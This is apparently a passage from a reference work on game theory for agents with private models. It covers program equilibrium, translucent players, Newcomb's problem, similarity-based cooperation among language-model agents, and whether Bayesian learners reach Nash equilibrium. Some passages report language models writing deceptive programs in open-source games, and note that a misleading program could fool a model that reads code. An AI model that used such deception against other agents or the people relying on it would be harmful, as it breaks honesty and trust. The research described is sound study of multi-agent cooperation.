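People have also written programs for such games. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in each other's code. As far as he remembers, the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. Filan entered a later tournament for short JavaScript programs, many of which searched for a passage of code that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan points out that each person could submit three programs, so someone could have submitted two that cooperated only with the third and helped it win.

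Language models make it possible to try this on a larger scale, because they can read and write code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) represents each agent's strategy as source code, which a language model reads before writing a program to play against it. The paper uses FairBot to explain how such programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a language model that reads a program predicts what it will do rather than proving it. A misleading program could therefore fool the model, as the tournament winner fooled the programs that looked for words.

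In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which each side could read the other's code. Some of the strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive. This suggests that readable code doesn't by itself prevent deception when the reader can't fully check what the code will do.

### Whether transparency helps cooperation

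Mutual transparency makes cooperation possible in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't guarantee it. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Players who want to cooperate still have to choose suitable programs. FairBot and the ε-grounded program make this easier than the copy-matching program, because the players don't have to agree on the details of their programs.

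It is harder to say which program is best. For any program, someone could write another that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with one that always defects. It therefore rewards programs that can be exploited and punishes FairBot for guarding against exploitation. The researchers doubt that anyone would meet such a program in practice, but they found no satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes it. Oesterheld says in the interview that "robust" has no agreed formal definition either.

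Transparency also makes threats more effective. Suppose the column player publishes first, with a program that cooperates 40% of the time if the other program always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The row player's best reply is to cooperate every time and accept 1.2, while the column player gets 4.2. If the row player couldn't see the program, the threat would not affect its choice. But if both players publish programs like this at the same time, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each player gets 1.

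In a game with several reasonable outcomes, even programs designed to cooperate may not settle on the same one. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but don't resolve them. They think agreement would be even harder to reach among three players dividing a prize by majority vote.

The outcome also depends on which player can read the other's program. The investor needed to simulate the manager, but the manager didn't need to know anything about the investor's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect if only one program is readable. The readable program can't read the other's code, so it can't make its cooperation depend on that code. Its owner does better by submitting a program that always defects, and the other player then defects too.

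## When one agent's choice is linked to another's

Two agents' choices can be linked even when neither agent can read the other's program. An interactive POMDP leaves no room for this, although neither of the autonomy assumptions rules it out. In deriving the belief update, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume without comment that *j*'s choice doesn't depend on *i*'s choice on the same turn:

$$P(a_j \mid a_i, is) = P(a_j \mid is).$$

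Here the interactive state, *is*, includes *j*'s model, so even someone who knew that model would learn nothing more about *j*'s action from *i*'s. This assumption is reasonable if the agents act at the same moment, since neither can react to the other. It fails if *j* learns *i*'s decision before acting.

The framework makes a second, less obvious independence assumption. When *i* compares its possible actions, it uses the same belief about *j*'s model for all of them. This is a mistake if the two agents are so alike that *i*'s choice is evidence of how *j* thinks.

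### A decision that might leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued carries a penalty *p*, so each firm does better to sue, whatever the other does. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, in which case the other firm will sue too. If a firm expects the other not to sue unless there is a leak, suing is worth *r* − ε*p* and not suing is worth 0. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, a 10% chance of a leak is enough to remove the incentive to sue.

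Halpern and Pass call players translucent if they may believe that a change in their own strategy would change what the others do. Ordinary game theory treats players as opaque. A translucent player who intends to use strategy *s* has a separate belief, μ with the subscript *s*, *s*′, for each strategy *s*′ it could switch to. Sticking with *s* is rational if, for every *s*′,

$$\sum_t \mu_{s,s}(t)\,u(s,t) \;\geq\; \sum_t \mu_{s,s'}(t)\,u(s',t),$$

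where *t* stands for the other players' strategies. For an opaque player, the beliefs on the two sides are the same.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. Consider a player who intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. Cooperating is worth β*b* − *c*. If the player switches to defecting, it saves *c*, but it believes the other player will notice with probability α and defect as well. The probability that the other cooperates then falls to (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperation is at least as good when

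$$\beta b - c \geq (1-\alpha)\beta b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha\beta b \geq c.$$

Suppose *b* is 3, *c* is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.8. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2. The player should cooperate, since αβ*b* is 1.2, which exceeds *c*. If β were 0.6, αβ*b* would be 0.9 and the player should defect, because a player who expects less cooperation has less to lose by getting caught.

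The first player's choice depends on whether they believe the other player can read them, even if the other player can't detect anything. Two people may therefore cooperate because each overestimates how easily the other can read them.

Halpern and Pass also examine which strategies rationality rules out if players can hold any beliefs of this kind. They assume that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on. The strategies that remain possible are those left after repeatedly removing any strategy whose best payoff is below another strategy's worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, cooperating can bring 3 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so cooperation is not removed.

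### What translucency might explain

People often cooperate in experiments where defecting would earn them more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate more when the benefit is higher and less when the cost is higher, as the condition αβ*b* ≥ *c* predicts. In public goods games, they contribute more in larger groups. If each token in the pot returns ρ to every one of *N* players, a translucent player should contribute when

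$$\alpha\beta\rho(N-1) \geq 1-\rho.$$

If the return is 0.4, as in the earlier game, and α and β are the same as in the first example, a player should keep its tokens in a group of four but contribute them in a group of five. In the larger group, more people might notice a player keeping its tokens and respond by withholding their own.

In the published version of *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) also discuss an experiment by Shafir and Tversky. About 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. Translucency would explain the difference, because players who know the other's choice have no reason to fear that their own decision will affect that choice. But it would not explain why about 10% cooperated even when they knew.

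One objection is that participants in these experiments are usually anonymous and play over computers, so nobody can see them looking guilty. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, even though they arguably don't apply there. They cite Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well others can detect their lies.

This is plausible, but the evidence is only indirect. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether participants believe they are translucent and estimate α. They also found that an older theory, in which players care about total welfare and the worst-off player, predicts the same patterns in the games they studied. They suspect that several factors contribute to cooperation.

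### Playing against a near-copy

Now suppose no information leaks, but the two players think alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that such similarity is increasingly common among AI agents, since many run on the same language model. Two such agents might know only that they gave the same answers 95% of the time in extensive tests.

If *i* plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against such an agent, it could reason that *j* will probably make the same choice as it does. Let *x* be the probability that they make the same choice. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the expected payoff is 3*x* for cooperating and *x* + 5(1 − *x*) = 5 − 4*x* for defecting. Cooperating is better if *x* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 95%, the expected payoff is 2.85 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

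Here *j* doesn't learn anything about *i*. The link is different both from a leak and from the readable programs of the previous section, and each would require a different change to an interactive POMDP:

| | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeing a model** | *j* reads *i*'s program | *j*'s observations would depend on *i*'s model |
| **Seeing a choice** | *j* hears what *i* has decided before she acts | *j*'s action would depend on *i*'s action on the same turn |
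| **Inferring a choice from one's own** | *i* expects *j* to choose as it does | *i*'s belief about *j*'s model would depend on which action *i* is considering |

Non-observability rules out only seeing a model. The framework already lets agents observe each other's actions, as when *j* hears a door creak, but they observe them too late to respond on the same turn. A modeller could handle a leak by dividing each turn into several steps, so that *j* hears of *i*'s plan before she acts. Halpern and Pass considered something similar, but found it hard to define what a player "intends" to do when each leak can lead to a new plan, which may also leak.

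An extra step would not help an agent facing a near-copy, because no information passes between the players. An agent that plans as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe would defect, because it holds its belief about the other player, *j*, fixed while it compares its own actions.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have mostly debated this kind of reasoning through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to decision theory in 1969. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the closed box empty.

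If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. But the contents of the closed box are fixed before people choose, so whatever it contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) credits Steven Brams and David Lewis with noticing in the 1970s that Newcomb's problem closely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar player. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to cooperating, and a full closed box corresponds to the other player cooperating.

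### The causal and the evidential argument

Causal decision theory recommends choosing an action for what it brings about. In the dilemma against a near-copy, the argument for defecting is:

1. *i*'s choice has no effect on *j*'s.
2. Whatever *j* chooses, *i* gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0.
3. If one action is better than another whatever happens outside an agent's control, the agent should take it.

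Some philosophers question the first premise when the players are exact copies. If both run the same program on the same input, the program's output determines both actions. On this view, which its proponents call functional decision theory, the actions are logically linked even though neither causes the other.

The second premise is also less convincing for exact copies, because the outcomes in which they choose differently can't occur. Those outcomes can occur with near-copies, so the premise holds for them.

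Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Evidential decision theorists reply that *i* should weigh each outcome by how likely it is given the action. Defecting would bring 5 if *j* cooperated, but if *i* defects, there is only a 5% chance that *j* will cooperate. The first section of this reference noted that defecting is better by 1 + *p* if *p*, the probability of *j* cooperating, is the same for both actions, but evidential theorists deny that *p* is the same.

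Their own argument for cooperating is:

1. *j* makes the same choice as *i* 95% of the time, whether *i* cooperates or defects.
2. *i*'s choice is therefore strong evidence of *j*'s.
3. An agent should take the action with the highest expected payoff, given that it takes that action.

The first premise requires more than a high rate of agreement. Suppose each player independently defects 97.5% of the time. They will make the same choice about 95% of the time, but *j* is just as likely to defect when *i* cooperates as when *i* defects. A test score of 95% can't show that *i*'s choice is evidence of *j*'s unless the tests include enough cases in which *i* cooperated.

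One objection to the second premise is that *i* may already know its own inclinations. If it notices that it is inclined to defect, it can infer that *j* probably is too, and its final choice then provides no further evidence about *j*. An evidential theorist can answer that near-copies share the whole process of deciding, including the last step, and that *i* doesn't know the outcome of that process until it has finished.

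Causal theorists object that the third premise implies people should act for the sake of good news. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a liking for getting up early, which is itself harmless. Staying in bed would be a sign of not having the gene, but it wouldn't protect anyone's heart. Evidential theorists reply that people already know whether they like getting up early, so they learn nothing about their genes by forcing themselves to stay in bed. This reply is stronger than the matching objection about near-copies, because people can know their tastes in advance more easily than the result of their own deliberation.

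Evidential theorists can also point out that players who cooperate with near-copies end up with more than those who defect. Causal theorists answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, and that any of them whose partner cooperated would have got 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Both statements are true, so the payoffs alone can't settle which choice is rational.

### Choosing a policy before the players compare themselves

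The disagreement largely disappears for someone who designs an agent in advance and knows that the other agent will learn how similar the two agents are. Oesterheld and colleagues study games in which each designer submits a policy, and each policy receives a number measuring how different the two policies are before choosing an action. Changing one's policy changes this number, which can cause the other agent to act differently. A causal theorist can therefore also favour a policy that cooperates with similar agents.

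In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each designer chooses a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

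Suppose the first designer lowers its threshold to make its agent defect more often:

| First threshold | First agent cooperates | Second agent cooperates | First designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |

The first agent defects more, but the gap between the thresholds also makes the second agent defect more. The first agent's cooperation falls by two percentage points for each point the second agent's falls. In this game, a player always gains 1 by defecting and 3 from the other player's cooperation, so the first designer loses 3 for every 2 it gains. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because it widens the gap without any gain from defecting. Both designers choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

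Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. At a shared threshold of 0.5, for example, each agent cooperates only half the time. The form of the error also matters. If it follows a normal distribution and mutual cooperation is worth 2 instead of 3, the agents cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium of this kind.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every outcome in which each player gets at least its threat point, the same range that readable programs allow. Some of these outcomes depend on artificial measures, such as one that treats two policies as identical although they behave differently. With more natural measures, and in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium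 improves on for both of them.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way in a more complex dilemma, where mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. When two networks took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. When each network was first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random policies, 26 of 28 pairs then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 pairs was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but cooperated less once they began adapting to each other.

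In an interactive POMDP, such a similarity score would violate non-observability because it depends on both agents' policies. Neither agent needs to see the other's code, but something outside them has to compare the policies and report the result reliably.

### Similarity as an assumption about switching

Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for players who reason from similarity themselves. A player who considers switching from strategy *s* to *s*′ assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay with *s*. (This *b* is a degree of similarity, unlike the benefit *b* above.) In a symmetric two-player game, both players using *s* is an equilibrium if, for every *s*′,

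$$u(s,s) \geq u\big(s',\; b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\big).$$

When *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, *s* must be the best strategy for two players who always use the same one.

With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, mutual defection is an equilibrium only if *b* is at most 1/4, and full cooperation only if *b* is at least 2/3. Between those values, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is two-thirds when *b* is 0.5. The minimum of 2/3 for *b* corresponds to the maximum of 1/3 for ε in the ε-grounded FairBot, which copies its opponent with probability 1 − ε.

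Kundu and colleagues then gave nine language models similarity scores from 0% to 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at high scores, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% at a score of 80%, and it never cooperated at the highest scores.

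The best choice depends on both the score and what a player assumes the other will do when they don't act alike. Most often, the models assumed that the other player would then defect. With the payoffs above, this makes cooperation worthwhile once the score passes 1/3. A few assumed that the other player would do the opposite of their own choice, which raises the threshold to 5/7.

The models sometimes cooperated without real evidence that they were similar. Three cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In further tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar and cooperated more reliably than when they were given calculated scores.

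## Whether agents with private models reach equilibrium

An agent in an interactive POMDP plans a best response to what it believes about the others, while in a Nash equilibrium each agent's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. An agent that is wrong about another may therefore choose a strategy that isn't a best response to the other's actual behaviour, and it can easily be wrong if it can't see the other's model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether their agents would reach an equilibrium, and of what kind.

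### What two players have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, studied how little players need to know for their play to be an equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium by definition, even if no player knows anything about the others' payoffs or reasoning.

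In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 from the column player if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If each knew what the other would show, one of them would want to change. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what that player will do, which they call a conjecture. The row player picks either heads or tails, and "heads with probability 50%" describes the column player's uncertainty about that pick.

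They prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows:

- both players' payoffs;
- that the other player is rational;
- the other player's conjecture.

Suppose the column player thinks the row player will show heads with probability 70%. She wants the coins to differ, so she will show tails. The row player knows her conjecture and her payoffs, and knows that she is rational, so the row player is certain she will show tails and will show tails to match. But she also knows the row player's conjecture, so she can't keep thinking it will probably show heads. Every conjecture except 50% leads to a similar contradiction.

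"Know" here only means "give probability 1 to", and neither player has to know that the other knows any of this. So with two players, equilibrium doesn't depend on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger themselves, had written that equilibrium did depend on common knowledge.

For agents with private models, the difficult condition is knowing the other player's conjecture, because they can't observe it directly. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, a car buyer may know what the salesman expects of her because she has seen his statistics on how customers bargain. Similarly, an agent that can observe the information another agent receives can work out what that agent believes. Aumann and Brandenburger don't claim that this happens often. They also point out that their conditions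 are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little.

### Three or more players

With three or more players, two of them may hold different conjectures about a third, so it isn't clear what the equilibrium would be. Problems can arise even if they agree about each individual. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two people play matching pennies while a third, Matt, either takes 2 for certain or bets that the coins will match. The bet pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't.

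In the only Nash equilibrium, the two coins are independent and each is equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is then worth 1.5, so Matt takes the 2. Now suppose Matt thinks the coins will match 75% of the time, though each is still equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. The other two players each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails, so any choice they make is a best response. All three are rational, know what the others think, and agree about each player taken separately, yet their conjectures are not an equilibrium.

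For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore add two conditions. The players must have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Further examples show that it isn't enough for players to know each other's conjectures, and to know that they know them, up to some finite depth. These are much stronger conditions than those for two players, and *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of such results, ends up dissatisfied with this way of justifying Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior. (*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* also finds it hard to settle what rationality implies in games with several moves.)

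### Learning to predict by playing

Players who can't see each other's beliefs might still learn to predict each other if they play the same game many times. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies for the whole repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every past action, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to those beliefs. It doesn't have to know the other players' payoffs, or even believe that the other players are rational.

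The players' starting beliefs do have to leave room for what the others will really do. Let *P* be the true probabilities of the different ways the game could go, given the strategies the players have chosen, and let *Q* be one player's beliefs about this. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if

$$Q = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)P'$$

for some λ above zero, where *P*′ can be anything. A player who gives even a 1% probability to the other's actual strategy meets this condition.

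A grain of truth also limits how long a player can go on making bad predictions. The beliefs *Q* give every history at least λ times its true probability, so the ratio of *P* to *Q* can never exceed 1/λ. Whenever a forecast is wrong, the logarithm of that ratio tends to rise. If the other player has two actions, it rises by at least 2*d*² on average in a round where the forecast is off by *d*. The expected number of rounds with an error of at least *d* is therefore no more than

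$$\frac{\ln(1/\lambda)}{2d^2}.$$

If λ is 1%, then on average the forecast will be off by ten percentage points or more in at most about 230 rounds. If λ is 0.01%, the limit only doubles.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which means that every event with a positive probability under *P* also has a positive probability under *Q*. Suppose the column player cooperates at first, tosses a coin each round to decide whether to stop, and then defects for ever. She first defects in round *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, but the row player thinks the probability is 3/4ⁿ. No fixed λ works for every *n*, so there is no grain of truth. While she is still cooperating, the row player always forecasts a 75% chance that she will stop in the next round, when the true chance is 50%. But she is certain to stop eventually, and after that the row player predicts her perfectly.

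### What the convergence theorem promises

Levy (2015) restates the theorem in *Limits to Rational Learning*. If all players best respond to their beliefs and those beliefs satisfy absolute continuity, then play eventually becomes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. Play need not settle on one equilibrium and can resemble different ones at different times.

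Kalai and Lehrer asked whether play must also come close to an exact equilibrium, and Levy answered that it need not. In his six-player example, four players are occasionally slightly wrong about what a fifth will do, and their own behaviour is very sensitive to this error. If they wrongly assign probability 0.001 to one of the fifth player's actions, the equilibrium probabilities of their own actions can shift by 0.1. The errors shrink fast enough for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but the shifts shrink so slowly that someone who watched for ever could distinguish the play from that of any exact equilibrium.

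The example depends on finely tuned payoffs, and Levy leaves open whether anything similar can happen with two players or in typical games. Kalai and Lehrer had also shown that, over any fixed number of rounds, play approaches the play of an exact equilibrium. The condition on starting beliefs is a much bigger worry for an agent that wants to know whether learning will work.

That condition is more demanding in infinite games than in finite ones. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, observe that in a finite game it does little more than ensure that players can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinite game, it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

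For instance, suppose the column player tosses a fair coin every round, and the row player uses fictitious play, starting from the belief that every frequency of heads is equally likely. The row player's forecasts approach 50%, which is correct. But the row player gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly a half, which in fact has probability one. Absolute continuity therefore fails, although the row player learns everything it needs for the next round. Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky later found weaker conditions that still lead to equilibrium. These require players only to give positive probability to strategies close to the true one.

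Even the weaker conditions connect the players' beliefs awkwardly. Each player's actions depend on their beliefs about the other, so each player's beliefs must allow for the actions that the other's beliefs lead to. Sandroni and Werlang therefore call absolute continuity a "coordination assumption."

### Wrong beliefs that nothing contradicts

Learning corrects a belief only if the agent observes something that bears on it. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent best responds to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. Those beliefs may still be wrong about moves that nobody tries.

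The shopkeeper from the earlier example earns 4 a year by opening if the rival has high costs and loses 6 if the rival has low costs. Suppose the shopkeeper can close again after a bad year and discounts each later year by a factor of 0.9. Opening in a town with a high-cost rival is then worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 in total. If the shopkeeper gives this a probability *q*, trying it is worth

$$40q - 6(1-q),$$

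which is positive when *q* is above about 13%. A shopkeeper who starts at 20% opens and finds out. One who starts at 10% expects to lose 1.4, so it stays out. If the rival in fact has high costs, the shopkeeper never discovers this, and it passes up 4 a year for ever. It hasn't neglected the value of information either, since the calculation already includes what it would learn by trying.

Someone who only saw what happened in the town couldn't tell this from a Nash equilibrium. If the rival really did plan a price war against any newcomer, staying out would be the best response, and the plan would cost the rival nothing because it would never have to carry it out. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem uses this. When players see every action, replacing what a player would really do after an untried move with what the others think it would do doesn't change the play.

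The replacement no longer works when agents don't see everything that happens. Suppose *j* shows a coin every round, always heads, because she likes heads. Agent *i* can pass for 0 or bet on heads, which wins 1 if right and loses 2 if wrong. It sees the coin only if it bets. If *i* is certain that *j* tosses the coin fairly, it expects to lose 0.5 on each bet, so it always passes. This is a subjective equilibrium, but it doesn't resemble any Nash equilibrium, because *i* would bet if it knew that *j* always shows heads.

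### Convergence in interactive POMDPs

Agents in an interactive POMDP are often in this position, because they learn what others do only from signals such as creaks. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, generalised Kalai and Lehrer's approach to such agents. An agent's beliefs about the world and the other agent imply a probability for every sequence of observations it might make. The two agents' actual plans determine the true probabilities. If both agents' starting beliefs are compatible with the true probabilities, in a sense like absolute continuity, their behaviour reaches an approximate subjective equilibrium in finite time and approaches a subjective equilibrium in the limit.

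Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also found it hard to demonstrate this on a computer, because they struggled to find starting beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth. In the tiger problem, the difficulty appears only in the long run. Hearing is unreliable, so any finite series of growls and creaks has a positive probability whatever the other agent does. But if *i* considers only models in which *j* opens a door about every fourth turn, and *j* really opens one about every sixth, *i* will have given probability zero to the actual long-run frequency of creaks.

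Finite nesting makes this worse because each agent can model only opponents at lower levels than its own. Two agents can't each be at a lower level than the other, so at least one must model the other at the wrong level. They may still predict each other correctly in games where an extra level of reasoning doesn't change behaviour, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every level defects. In games such as matching pennies, an extra level usually does change behaviour.

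Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz see their results as a reason to doubt equilibrium as a solution concept for settings like these. That seems right, since a designer who can't tell whether agents will reach an equilibrium has little reason to assume they are in one. However, the same problem affects interactive POMDPs. An agent whose beliefs exclude the other's real strategy has no guarantee that its best response will do well. The receiver in the ultimatum game, for example, did poorly when it mistook a scheming sender for a random one.

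### Learning and optimising together

Choosing priors that give some probability to a wide range of strategies does not always solve this problem. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs meet a diversity condition called neutrality, each player chooses a best response that the other was certain it would not play.

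Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises the result. In outline, the following premises cannot all be true in a large class of games:

1. Each player plays a best response to its beliefs.
2. For each player there is a set of strategies that the other can learn to predict.
3. The strategy that each player actually chooses is in that set.
4. The sets are diverse, so that if one contains a strategy, the other contains simple variations on it.

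A simplified version of the argument, applied to matching pennies, uses only strategies that do not randomise. If *b* is the row player's best response to its beliefs, then *b* prescribes either heads or tails after any history. By the third premise, the column player can learn *b*. By the fourth, the row player can learn a simple variation on *b*, in which the column player works out what *b* would do next and shows the opposite side.

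If the column player uses this variation, the row player loses every round. But by the second premise, the row player should learn to predict her, and by the first premise, it would then win every round. The premises therefore contradict each other.

The theorem still allows some beliefs to work. If each player is certain from the start that the other tosses a fair coin, then tossing a coin is a best response, and if both do so, both beliefs are correct. But these beliefs are not at all diverse, and the players must already be in equilibrium before the first round, so the example explains very little about how players could learn to reach equilibrium.

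Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the second premise is too strong. Players don't need to learn to predict every strategy in a set, only those that would be optimal for the other player. Under this weaker premise, beliefs can meet the conditions in an important class of games that includes coordination games. In Hi-lo, for example, a player should choose high if they think the probability that the other will do so is more than 1/11. If both start at 50%, both choose high in the first round, and each learns that the other always does. It doesn't matter that neither could have predicted a strategy that nobody had a reason to use. Norman's reply is convincing for games in which the players want to be predictable, but less so for games in which each gains by being unpredictable.

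### When the other player's payoffs are uncertain

Nachbar's result holds even when players know each other's payoffs. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

They start from a game like matching pennies and shift each payoff by a small random amount before play begins. Each player learns its own payoffs but not the other's, and the payoffs then stay the same for the rest of the game. The reason that prediction fails is easiest to see if the players care only about the current round:

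1. A rational player will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose a win with tails is worth 1.04 to the column player, and her other payoffs are unchanged. She is then indifferent only if her forecast for heads is exactly 2/4.04, or about 49.5%.
2. Her forecast depends on the history of play. Her own payoffs don't affect it, because chance drew them separately from the other player's.
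3. Since her payoffs came from a continuous range, the probability that any given history will lead to exactly the forecast that makes her indifferent is zero. She will almost certainly have a definite preference in every round, and so will the row player.
4. If the row player learned to predict her, it would become nearly certain of her next choice and would match it. If she learned to predict the row player, she would become nearly certain of its choice and avoid it. The coins can't both match and differ, so at least one of them fails.

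If the payoffs changed at random every round, a forecast of 50% could stay accurate, because neither player could know which option the other would favour in that round. John Harsanyi used this idea in 1973 to explain mixed strategies. When the payoffs are fixed, each choice a player makes is evidence about that player's later choices, and the other player's response to that evidence can change those choices.

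Two players who use fictitious play in ordinary matching pennies fail to predict each other in a similar way. Over a long game, each shows heads about half the time, so their forecasts settle near 50% and average play looks like the equilibrium. But each forecast is just above or below 50%, which determines that player's next choice. The players show the same side for long stretches before they switch. An onlooker who always guessed that the column player would repeat her last choice would nearly always be right, even though the row player's forecast would stay near 50%.

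### Why the beliefs leave out the believer

A kind of self-reference underlies these results. To predict *j*, agent *i* has to predict an agent that is predicting *i*. Agent *i*'s best response depends on everything it thinks *j* might do, and is often more complicated than any of those possibilities.

Suppose that *i* considers every program that chooses a move within one minute. To find a best response, *i* has to work out what all of these programs would do and weigh the results. This takes far longer than a minute, so *i*'s own strategy is not on the list. If *j* uses the same list, each agent gives zero probability to the strategy the other is using. Raising the limit to an hour doesn't help, because finding a best response then takes longer than an hour. Raising it for only one agent helps that agent, but the other is still wrong.

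The problem remains if the list has no time limit. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, starts with a prior that covers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can find the best action under this prior, so AIXI gives zero probability to any environment that contains another AIXI.

Researchers call this the grain of truth problem. A solution is a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

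### Oracles that may toss a coin

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proposed such a set in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agents can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The program may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

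The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 50%, the oracle would return yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 50%, the oracle would return no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 50%, with the oracle returning yes half the time.

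When two players of matching pennies both consult the oracle, the row player asks whether the column player is more likely than not to show heads, the column player asks the same about the row player, and the oracle answers so that each shows heads half the time. The simplified version of Nachbar's argument does not apply here, because a strategy that does the opposite of a coin toss is also a coin toss. The proof that such an oracle exists relies on a fixed-point theorem, as does Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium.

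With the oracle, the strategies that programs can compute include best responses to beliefs about those same strategies, so an agent's prior can cover all of them and still contain a grain of truth. This doesn't conflict with Foster and Young's result, which concerns almost all payoffs in a continuous range, because most numbers in such a range are uncomputable.

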